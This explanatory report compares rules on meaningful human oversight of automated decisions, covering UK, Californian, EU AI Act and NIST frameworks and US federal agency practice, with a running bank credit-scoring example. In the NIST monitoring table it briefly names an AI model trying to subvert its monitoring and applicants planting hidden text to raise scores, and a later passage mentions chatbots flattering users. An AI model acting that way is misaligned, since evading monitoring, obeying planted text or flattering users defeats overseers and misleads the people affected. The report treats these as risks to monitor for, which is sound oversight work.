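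Article 22A puts the word "meaningful" into the statute by defining a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision is reached by profiling. The Act doesn't list authority, competence or time as factors. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations that specify when involvement is or isn't meaningful. The law firm Kennedys, in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, advises companies to watch for these regulations.

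For now, the details come from draft guidance published on 31 March 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) tells companies to consider together whether the system makes a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant, and whether a human was meaningfully involved. A company that misidentifies the decision may check for human involvement at the wrong step. In one of the ICO's examples, a hospital's software sorts incoming patients by urgency. A doctor will eventually see each patient, but the order in which they wait is already a significant decision, and if nobody was meaningfully involved in setting that order, the decision was automated.

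The same reasoning applies to hiring. *AI and recruitment*, by the law firm Edwin Coe, calls CV screening and candidate-ranking tools a textbook example of automated decision-making. That is clearly right if the software rejects people before a recruiter sees them, because even a thoughtful interview with the remaining candidates doesn't help those already rejected. Ranking is less clear-cut, because a recruiter might still read every CV. Keystone Law, another law firm, advises employers that a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome, which is close to the EU guidelines.

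In a draft impact assessment in May, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026, ahead of a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

The Act discourages nominal human review mainly by reducing the benefit of pretending that a person made the decision. A British bank may now automate most credit decisions if it tells applicants about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Passing off automated refusals as human ones would still save the bank some work, but it no longer needs to do so to avoid a ban. That incentive mostly remains for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, because Article 22B allows companies to automate those only under narrow conditions.

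### California's three elements

California's privacy regulator chose a more specific definition. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the reviewer:

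- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision,
- reviews and analyses the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any of the three is missing, the business must notify people before it uses the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision about them, and usually let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if, for example, it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Significant decisions include lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare decisions. Much of a bank's lending data is exempt from California's act because federal financial privacy law covers it, so the bank is more likely to encounter these rules when it hires staff.

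The second element is the most useful because it requires the reviewer to do something. A manager who understands the system and could overrule it but only clicks "confirm" doesn't meet it. An investigator would still have to prove that no analysis took place, and the regulations set no minimum time for analysis.

Earlier drafts of California's rule were broader, covering technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, including by providing an output that serves as a key factor in it. That would have been close to the EU court's test in SCHUFA. Under the final text, an officer who studies each file counts as involved even if they follow the score nearly every time.

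| Rule | When human involvement counts | What applies when it doesn't | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, under the regulators' guidelines | The reviewer has authority and competence, considers all relevant data and has actual influence | Prohibition with three exceptions | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR Article 22, for a credit agency's score | The lender's review doesn't help the agency if the lender draws strongly on the score | Prohibition with three exceptions | Ruling of 7 December 2023 |
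| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | It is "meaningful", taking account of the extent of profiling | Permission with four safeguards, and narrow conditions for sensitive data | In effect since 5 February 2026 |
| California's regulations | The reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | Notice, explanation on request and usually an opt-out | In effect since 1 January 2026, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 |

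### What the European Data Protection Supervisor would add

On 23 September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The paper is more demanding than any of the legal tests, though it offers no legal interpretation. It defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. It focuses on real-time oversight, when someone can still stop an output from taking effect.

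The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" if it is active and improves the quality of decisions, and "effective" if it has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or making results fairer. The two overlap a great deal, but oversight can improve a decision without improving the outcome, as when an officer corrects the refusal of the translator's application a week after someone else has bought the flat.

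Both definitions depend on results, whereas the guidelines and the Californian rules are about the reviewer's position and conduct. An officer who has full authority and reads every file carefully would pass the legal tests even if their changes made the bank's decisions slightly worse, but their oversight would not be meaningful under the EDPS's definition.

Most of the paper concerns twelve assumptions that the EDPS considers wrong or too optimistic. Two are about the technology: that a system will only meet the conditions it was designed for, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Three are about the operators, who supposedly know what to do, are able to do it, and intend to protect the people affected. The other seven concern how people and systems work together:

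- Automation doesn't influence human judgement.
- A decision isn't automated if a human supervises the system.
- Operators have the authority to decide.
- A human and a machine together work better than either alone.
- Operators have suitable means of overriding the system.
- Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a system's defects.

Some cases in the paper would be hard to defend under any of the legal tests. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override its decisions, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

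Australia's Robodebt scheme is a harder case for the legal tests. Between 2016 and 2019, it matched tax data with welfare recipients' reported income and sent out debt notices where the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system, but management wanted volume and many staff processed notices without proper review. Such an organisation could produce evidence of authority and competence and still have no real oversight. An investigator who looked at what staff did would find that it failed both the regulators' requirement of actual influence and California's requirement of analysis.

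The paper proposes a "presumption of automation by default" to address the problem of the nominal reviewer. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting alone and apply effective oversight accordingly. The EDPS does not claim that every recommendation system legally makes automated decisions. Still, the presumption would improve on current practice, because the bank would have to plan for the possibility that its officers follow the score, instead of waiting for an applicant to prove that they do. The paper isn't binding, so a company can ignore the presumption.

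The EDPS paper's practical proposals begin with four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues: the operator needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. To meet them, the EDPS recommends decent working conditions, enough time for each review, training, and protection for employees who overrule the system. It also recommends explainable decisions and clear interfaces, and says organisations shouldn't use the operator as a scapegoat when the system fails. The paper also discusses regular audits, checks on samples of decisions, feedback from the people affected, and the "institutionalised distrust" that Laux proposed.

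Time and protection from reprisals seem the most valuable of these, because a company can provide both and an outsider can check that it has. Good intentions matter too, as Robodebt showed, but a regulator can examine a bonus scheme far more easily than an employee's motives.

### The proposed change to Article 22

EU legislators are now negotiating an amendment to Article 22 as part of a second Digital Omnibus, separate from the one that changed the AI Act in July 2026. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have replaced people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when companies may make them. In March, the digital rights network EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first compromise appeared to have dropped this change.

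The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the draft that member states discussed in June, keeps a narrower change. Its recital on Article 22 again describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but it also clarifies that, under the contract exception, an automated decision can be "necessary" even if a human could have made it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one.

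The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that negotiations with the Parliament would follow. They may take a while, since the proposal's privacy provisions have drawn more than 1,000 amendments, which the privacy organisation noyb analysed in its *Ranking* of the Parliament's members. Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 stays in force.

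The June wording would weaken the incentive to employ a nominal reviewer, though it wouldn't define meaningful involvement or change what "solely" means. A bank with a few hundred applications a month might now struggle to argue that it needs to automate its refusals, because its staff could easily read the files. Under the clarified exception, it could automate them openly and offer human intervention on request. The translator would gain a clear right to a second look, but would have to know about it and use it. Fewer applicants would have a person read their file before the bank turned them down.

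## What counts as monitoring, and who has to do it?

Under the EU AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk system monitors how it operates, and the provider collects performance data from the organisations that use it. Public authorities intervene when the deployer or provider reports a danger. All three depend on records that the system makes automatically. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "monitoring" for almost any measurement of a system after release, and does not specify who should do it.

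Suppose it is January 2028, the high-risk rules have started to apply, and the bank has bought a newly released scoring system from a software firm. The tax authority redesigns its income form, and the system begins to read freelancers' quarterly income as their annual income. Someone who earned 40,000 euros last year now appears to have earned 10,000. The system refuses more freelancers than before, but it doesn't crash or show an error message.

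The table shows the route this fault should take under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Who acts | On what data | What triggers the next step |
|---|---|---|
| The system, using logging that the provider built in (Article 12) | Events during operation | Someone examines the log |
| The bank, as deployer (Article 26(5)) | The system's operation, judged by the instructions for use | The bank has information the provider needs, suspects a risk or identifies a serious incident |
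| The software firm, as provider (Articles 72 and 20) | Performance data from deployers and other sources | The firm finds a breach of the Act, a risk or a serious incident |
| The software firm, as provider (Article 73) | What it knows about the incident and its likely cause | The authority receives the firm's report |
| The market surveillance authority (Article 73(8)) | The report, and any documents and logs it requests | The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures |

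### The log

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help both the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. When the football club compares faces at its gates, the log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

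No such list applies to a credit scorer. If the software firm logs only the time and the score, the bank will have a record of thousands of refusals but nothing that shows what caused them. If the firm also logs the income figure the system took from each form, an analyst could probably find the fault in an afternoon by comparing a few of these figures with the tax returns.

The bank and the firm must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is short for credit, because a borrower may stop paying in the third year of a five-year loan, when the record of how the system scored them could be gone. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator might know how the system was designed to work but not what it did. Banks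 are less likely to have this problem because they must keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

### What the bank has to notice

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so how well the bank monitors depends partly on what the software firm wrote. If the firm recommends comparing approval rates by occupation every month, the bank will probably see the fall among freelancers in February. If the firm only advises staff to watch for anomalies, the bank may not notice the fall until summer.

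What the bank must do next depends on what it finds:

- If it has information relevant to the provider's own monitoring, it passes that on.
- If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. A risk here is roughly a threat to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for such a product.
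- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the bank itself.

If a bank that scores 20,000 applications a month suspended the system, it would have to process them by hand or stop lending, so its managers have a strong incentive to decide that a dip in freelancers' approvals is not yet a reason to suspect a risk. The Act sets no error rate or number of complaints at which they must act. The bank and the firm would benefit from agreeing on a threshold in advance, such as a fall of ten percentage points in any occupation's approval rate within a month.

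A financial institution automatically satisfies the duty to monitor if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The exemption mentions only "the monitoring obligation", so the duties to warn others, suspend use and report incidents probably still apply. A furniture shop that used the same software to offer credit would normally have to follow all of Article 26(5).

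### What the software firm has to collect

For post-market monitoring, Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, rather than just wait for customers to complain. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

The provider can detect faults more easily than a single deployer because it can combine data from many customers. A small bank with 30 freelance applicants a month can hardly tell whether a fall in approvals comes from a fault or just a bad month. A provider with 100 such customers would have 3,000 applications a month to examine, and a large fall in approvals would be obvious. But the Act refers only to data that deployers "may" provide, and gives the provider no general right to see their files. It would have to negotiate access in its contracts and respect applicants'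 privacy.

The data is meant to let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include accuracy and human oversight, so the firm should arguably find out whether loan officers can still interpret and overrule the scores. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, such as a fraud detector at the bank that might send its flags to the credit scorer.

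The provider has to write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation, which must be ready before the system goes on sale. The Commission's guidance on these plans is due in September 2027, three months before the rules for listed uses take effect. A firm that wants to launch in December 2027 will have to draft its plan without the guidance or revise it within those three months.

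Once the firm has reason to think its system doesn't comply with the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately and to tell deployers. Other banks that use the system should therefore hear about the misread tax forms even if they haven't noticed anything wrong. If the system presents a risk, the firm must also inform the authority and investigate the causes with the bank that reported it.

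### When a fault becomes a serious incident

In draft guidance on reporting, the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's four kinds of serious harm: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An incident or malfunction counts even if it causes the harm indirectly.

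For the refused freelancers, the relevant harm is a breach of fundamental rights. EU law prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex and ethnic origin, but it doesn't protect freelancers as a group. The refusals might still be indirect discrimination if most of the freelancers whose income the system misread were women. The monitoring team can count the refusals, but someone with legal training has to judge whether they broke the law. A bank is therefore more likely to overlook such an incident than a hospital is to overlook a death.

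The time limits in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a reproduction of the provision, vary with the harm:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

These are outer limits, and the provider usually has to report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. A firm has longer to report a death than a power cut, plausibly because infrastructure failures and widespread infringements can harm many more people while the authority waits.

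A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The misread tax form affects one country, so the 15-day limit would probably apply. If a fault in the scoring model itself affected borrowers across Europe, the limit could be two days.

The wording is unclear about whose awareness starts the 15-day reporting period. If the bank's awareness counts and the bank waits a week to call the firm, the firm has only eight days left. Article 73 makes the deadline easier to meet by allowing an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one.

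After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The software firm will want to repair the form reader the same day, so it should first save a copy of the faulty version and tell the authority.

For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because other legislation already covers injuries. If a faulty insulin pump put its user in hospital, the incident would fall under the medical device rules. The same limit applies to providers of listed systems that have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

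The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) asked for examples of how the reporting duty interacts with other reporting regimes. This matters in practice for a bank, which may have to report the same fault to several authorities on different forms.

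### What the authorities can do

A market surveillance authority is a national body that checks whether products on sale comply with the law. It has seven days after receiving an incident report to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a withdrawal or recall if the risk is serious enough. It must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted. The software firm must provide, on request, the documents that demonstrate compliance and any logs it controls.

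If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the public bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body. The European Union's 2026 amendments let these bodies obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary. The equality body could then investigate the refusals of female freelancers without first working out which company holds the records.

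Under the amendments, some reports also go to the AI Office. If the software firm built the scorer on its own general-purpose AI model, it would report there instead of to the national authority. The AI Office can order a company to explain its system and give access to it, and can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to submit to an investigation. It can also order a company to retain data, which could stop the firm from deleting logs after six months, but only if the office learns of the fault before the logs are gone.

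Authorities mostly depend on companies' reports and on complaints, which the Act allows people to make. They don't continuously measure every system on the market. If neither the bank nor the firm notices the misread forms, authorities may not learn about them until a refused freelancer suspects that something is wrong and knows where to complain.

### When these duties start

For listed uses, the Digital Omnibus postponed the part of the Act containing the logging and deployer duties to December 2027. It did not expressly postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, so the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists both articles as applying from 2 August 2026 to providers of high-risk AI in certain regulated products.

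That reading is hard to put into practice because the postponed part includes both the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and the requirements that post-market monitoring is supposed to check. The September 2027 deadline for guidance on monitoring plans also suggests that legislators expected the duty to matter later. A cautious provider could still report a serious incident now, since reporting would be far less trouble than a dispute over whether it had to.

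### The draft logging standard

Two technical standards should help firms decide what to log. The European one, prEN 18229-1, went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. It is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

The draft's introduction describes a method for deciding which events to record, instead of a single list for all systems. The method starts from the purposes of logging in Article 12. The draft has separate clauses on events that help people analyse hazardous situations, indicate a substantial modification, support post-market monitoring, or help the deployer monitor operation. Another clause covers continually reassessing which events to log. After the trouble with the tax forms, for example, the software firm might start recording which version of the form each applicant submitted. For remote biometric identification, the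 draft follows the Act's list.

The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI system logging in general. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification, while the European standard fits that specification into EU law and maps it to the AI Act's requirements. ISO and the European standards body CEN have had an agreement since 1991 to avoid developing the same standard twice.

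A firm that claims to follow the European standard, prEN 18229-1, must also follow at least part of the international one, ISO/IEC 24970. A firm that followed only ISO/IEC 24970 would probably have to show separately how its logs satisfy Article 12. In early June 2026, neither standard was finished, though the international one had reached its final draft.

Even an excellent log leaves out much of what the bank needs to know. It can show that the system gave a freelancer 540 points and that an officer had the file open for nine minutes, but not whether the freelancer would have repaid the loan or whether the officer read the file. It won't include the applicant who gave up halfway through the form, or the branch manager who copied scores into a spreadsheet to screen job applicants. Auditors also use logs as evidence, but judging whether a score was right requires information from outside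 the system, such as tax returns and repayment records.

### NIST's broader definition

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) defines monitoring as "any type of measurement, potentially 'continuous'". Tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering all count if they concern a system that is at least partly in operation. A researcher who spent one afternoon watching loan officers use such a system would therefore be monitoring it, although that would hardly meet the requirement for active and systematic collection in Article 72 of the EU AI Act.

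The document, also known as NIST AI 800-4, comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It describes problems in the field and, like NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, imposes no duties.

The team held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 participants. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and adding others from their references and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The table gives an example of each from the document and a possible equivalent at the bank.

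| Category | Example from NIST AI 800-4 | Possible example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether a model has become stale | Whether scores have become less accurate since the tax form changed |
| Operational | How long a system is out of service | How often the scoring service is down |
| Human factors | How well people and AI perform together over time | How often officers overrule a score, and how often they are right |
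| Security | Whether a model is trying to subvert its monitoring | Whether applicants can raise their scores with hidden text in a document |
| Compliance | Whether people use a model in line with its acceptable-use policy | Whether a branch is using loan scores to hire staff |
| Large-scale impacts | Side effects of a system's use on others | Whether freelancers across a region are losing access to credit |

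Human factors monitoring and human oversight both concern people who work with a system, but they are different activities. A loan officer who overrules a system's score and approves the loan is exercising oversight, while an analyst who calculates that officers overrule 2% of scores is monitoring. The analyst's figures can show that oversight is failing, for instance if officers have stopped disagreeing with the score. Much of human factors monitoring is about ordinary users rather than overseers, including what they want from a chatbot, whether it flatters them, and how it changes their behaviour.

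Compliance monitoring checks whether a system meets laws, standards and policies, which may require human oversight. The bank's compliance team could confirm that the stop button works and that every officer has completed the training. The bank might pass both checks even if its officers sign refusals they haven't read. One workshop attendee asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring, given how many compliance failures there are.

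Human factors came up relatively more often in the workshops than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Their interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the proportions also depend on whom NIST invited and which papers the team chose. The document also focuses on advanced generative AI, so its findings may apply better to chatbots than to credit-scoring systems.

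### Why monitoring is difficult

Several of the problems that NIST's attendees raised would make the misread tax forms harder to find. One is a lack of ground truth, the correct answers needed to check a system's outputs. Rao and colleagues cite research that found these answers are often delayed, costly or unavailable after release. The problem is especially bad for a bank, which learns whether approved applicants repay but never learns whether the people it refused would have.

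The bank could fill the gap by lending to a random sample of applicants the system would refuse. If it lent 5,000 euros each to 200 of them and half repaid nothing, it would lose 500,000 euros. This would test the system well, but few managers would volunteer to pay for it, and a sample that small might include too few freelancers to reveal the fault.

Logs split across systems are a more mundane obstacle. The form reader may run on the bank's computers and the scoring model on the software firm's, while officers record their decisions in another program. If each system gives the same application a different reference number, it is hard to connect a misread income to the refusal it caused. The software firm may also be unable to share its logs, because they can contain personal data and its contracts with other customers may require confidentiality.

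Attendees repeatedly raised cost. They said that organisations may avoid monitoring because it is expensive, that human review adds to the expense, and that customers have little reason to pay for a monitoring feature. They also said it is hard to hire people who know what to measure. Other attendees wanted performance baselines and thresholds for deviations that would trigger a review. The AI Act doesn't set these baselines or thresholds, so a provider's monitoring plan seems the best place for them.

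Attendees also disagreed about, or didn't know, who should monitor, who should remedy incidents, and who could act on a finding. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act is much clearer about this than NIST's document. Responsibility is harder to assign for openly released models, because once anyone can download a model, its developer can't see every use or take it back. If the software firm built its scorer on such a model, the firm would still be the scorer's provider and would have to monitor it, even though the developer might know far more about the model's weaknesses.

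### Audits and human checks

The summary page of NIST's *New Report* lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing among the open questions. One attendee asked what the difference was. A reasonable answer is that monitoring produces measurements, while in an audit someone independent of the work compares evidence, including those measurements, with stated criteria. The bank's own team could monitor approval rates every month, and an outside auditor could examine once a year whether the team had chosen sensible measures and acted on the results. The boundary is less clear when outsiders test a system continuously. Attendees wanted lasting arrangements for such testing, since outside evaluations are often one-off events.

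Another open question is how to combine automated monitoring with monitoring that people validate. Software can check every application, which is too many for people to review, but it may miss the same problems as the system it checks. People can notice things that nobody programmed the software to look for. Attendees also asked how human reviewers should work alongside AI models that evaluate other models' outputs, but did not agree on an answer.

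At the bank, software might flag 300 of the month's 20,000 applications as suspicious. Staff could examine all 300, plus a random sample of 200 from the rest. If they found two wrong scores in that sample, the software probably missed about 200 errors across the month, though the true number could easily be a few dozen or several hundred because the sample is small. A bank that examined only the flagged cases could not estimate how many errors the software missed.

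## How do frameworks outside the EU arrange these duties?

Most frameworks outside the EU let an organisation decide what its human overseers do. The US standards agency NIST and Singapore's government have written voluntary frameworks. A White House memorandum binds American federal agencies but not companies. South Korea's AI Basic Act binds companies, though the government has postponed fines. California and New York regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but neither state's law requires a person to oversee individual decisions.

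### NIST's voluntary outcomes

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, describes outcomes that an organisation should achieve but does not prescribe methods. It groups these outcomes into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers a system's purpose and risks, "measure" covers testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" covers responding to them. The table gives the key wording of the four outcomes closest to the EU's duties, from NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023).

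| Outcome | Wording | What a bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3.2 | Policies "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations and oversight" | Write down who reviews credit scores, who may overrule them and who may switch the system off |
| Map 3.5 | Human oversight processes "are defined, assessed, and documented in accordance with organizational policies" | Test whether the review procedure works, and record the result |
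| Measure 2.4 | The "functionality and behavior of the AI system and its components" are "monitored when in production" | Track error rates and check the form reader separately from the scoring model |
| Manage 4.1 | "Post-deployment AI system monitoring plans are implemented", with mechanisms for users' input, "appeal and override, decommissioning, incident response, recovery, and change management" | Keep one plan that covers complaints, overruled scores, faults and updates |

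"Human-AI configurations" are ways of dividing work between people and an AI system. A bank where officers sign every refusal has a different configuration from one where they reopen files only after a complaint.

Map 3.5 goes further than Article 14 of the EU AI Act in one respect, because the organisation has to assess its oversight process as well as set it up. Map 3.5 includes neither a method nor a pass mark for that assessment. A bank could follow it closely by planting wrong scores among its files and counting how many its officers caught, or, arguably, by having its compliance team read the procedure once and approve it.

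Under the AI Act, the power to override an output is part of human oversight, whereas NIST's Manage 4.1 includes "appeal and override" in the monitoring plan. This helps in practice because a bank that plans for appeals and overrides as part of monitoring is more likely to count them. Under Measure 3.3, organisations should also let affected people appeal and use what they learn from the appeals to evaluate the system. If 30 of the 40 freelancers who appealed in February won, for example, the monitoring team would have an early sign that the system was misreading their tax forms.

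Very few of the outcomes specify who should achieve them. One exception is Govern 2.3, which makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risks. Manage 2.4 requires an organisation to assign responsibility for disengaging or deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, but lets the organisation choose who. The framework also sets no fixed split of duties between provider and deployer. A software firm and the bank that buys its product could both have well-organised policies and still each assume that the other is monitoring the form reader.

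NIST says the actions are not a checklist and accepts that some organisations will choose among the categories. A bank could therefore adopt Measure 2.4, skip Map 3.5, and truthfully tell its customers that it uses the framework. Anyone relying on that claim would need to ask which outcomes the bank chose. The framework sets no penalty for falling short.

American banks also answer to supervisors, who have begun to examine the same subjects. The OCC (2026), the federal regulator of national banks, has a framework for bank examiners that covers credit decisions among other uses. It has separate headings for human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls, for governance and accountability, and for performance monitoring. An examiner could therefore ask a bank who reviews its scores and who measures them, even if the bank ignored NIST's framework.

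NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), partly because of a White House instruction, according to the notice above the online edition. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Govern 3.2, the outcome on oversight roles, is in a category about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, so it will probably have to move even if its wording is kept. Organisations that cite outcomes by number in their policies or contracts will probably need to update those references.

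### Binding rules for American federal agencies

Federal agencies have less freedom to choose. In April 2025, the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which set minimum practices for agencies' riskier uses of AI. The memorandum, usually called M-25-21, replaced one from the Biden administration. It covers executive agencies, including independent regulators, but not AI in national security systems. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices.

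The practices apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. The protected interests include access to credit. If a federal agency that lends to farmers buys the bank's scoring system and its officials mainly rely on the score to decide who gets a loan, the use is high-impact, even if an official reviews each decision. The European Commission takes the same position on human review in its draft guidelines.

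The phrase "principal basis" still gives agencies more discretion than the EU's rules do. Vought notes that AI can contribute to a decision in a high-impact category without being high-impact, if its output isn't the principal basis for the decision. The farm lender could argue that its officials rely mainly on a site visit and treat the score as background. If a use falls in a category presumed to be high-impact, an official who concludes that it isn't high-impact has to document that conclusion and notify the agency's chief AI officer.

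In hiring, much can depend on this phrase. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, has advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably doesn't need the additional risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). In the EU, software intended to evaluate job candidates is treated as high-risk unless the provider shows that a narrow exemption applies.

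Agencies must follow seven practices for high-impact AI. Before they deploy a system, they have to test it and complete an impact assessment. An independent reviewer from inside the agency comments on the assessment, and whoever accepts the risk has to sign for it. Agencies also have to give users and the public a way to submit feedback, where appropriate. The other four practices correspond most closely to oversight and monitoring:

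- **Ongoing monitoring.** Agencies must test systems and have people review them periodically, where feasible. The monitoring has to be designed to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its context of use or the associated data.
- **Operator training.** Operators need enough periodic training, assessment and oversight to interpret the output, act on it and manage the risks. The training must be specific to the system and how the agency uses it.
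- **Human oversight.** Agencies must make human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable" for high-impact uses. Where practicable, the system should also have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm.
- **Appeals.** People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An agency may extend an appeals process it already has.

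The monitoring practice is the most concrete of these. A redesigned tax form counts as a change to the associated data, so the farm lender's monitoring plan should catch any incomes the system misreads as a result. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, what a deployer monitors for depends heavily on the provider's instructions.

The oversight practice is much vaguer than Article 14. It covers oversight, intervention and accountability in one sentence and doesn't list any abilities that the overseer needs. The farm lender could require an official to approve every refusal, or have one official check a sample each month, and call either arrangement "suitable". A footnote sensibly allows for safety mechanisms that have to act instantly and can't wait for a person's approval. The agency must still work out who oversees these mechanisms and who is accountable for them.

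Under M-25-21, an agency must safely discontinue a high-impact use of AI that doesn't meet the minimum practices. The deadline for documenting compliance was 3 April 2026. Losing the tool is a stronger remedy than a small fine, but the agency itself decides whether its use is high-impact and whether it complies. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public. A farmer whose application the system wrongly refused could use any appeal the agency offered, but probably couldn't sue the agency for breaching the memorandum.

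An agency can avoid some or all of the practices in two ways. The first is to run a pilot of limited scale and duration, which the chief AI officer must certify. People should be able to opt in and out when possible. The second is a waiver, which requires the chief AI officer to determine in writing that a requirement would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, must recertify the waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary, as far as law and government policy allow.

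### What agencies reported after the deadline

Agencies show compliance mainly through public inventories of their AI. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires most of them to list their uses annually and provide information about waivers. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop, a federal technology news site.

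After the April deadline, its reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The answers in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* varied widely:

| Agency | High-impact uses | What the agency reported |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Filled in all nine compliance fields; retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | 1 | Implemented every practice; paused or discontinued uses that fell short |
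| NASA | 1 | Had guardrails in place, though its inventory listed monitoring protocols as in progress and independent review as incomplete |
| State | 2 | Met some requirements; gave no information on an appeals process for either use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Had not yet met every requirement; reclassified a records management system as not high-impact |
| Energy | 2 before reclassification | Reclassified both as not high-impact |

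The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories or answered the reporters' questions. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's operations for more than 50 days. But the agencies had known the deadline for a year, and many of the practices came from the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, so they had had about two years to prepare.

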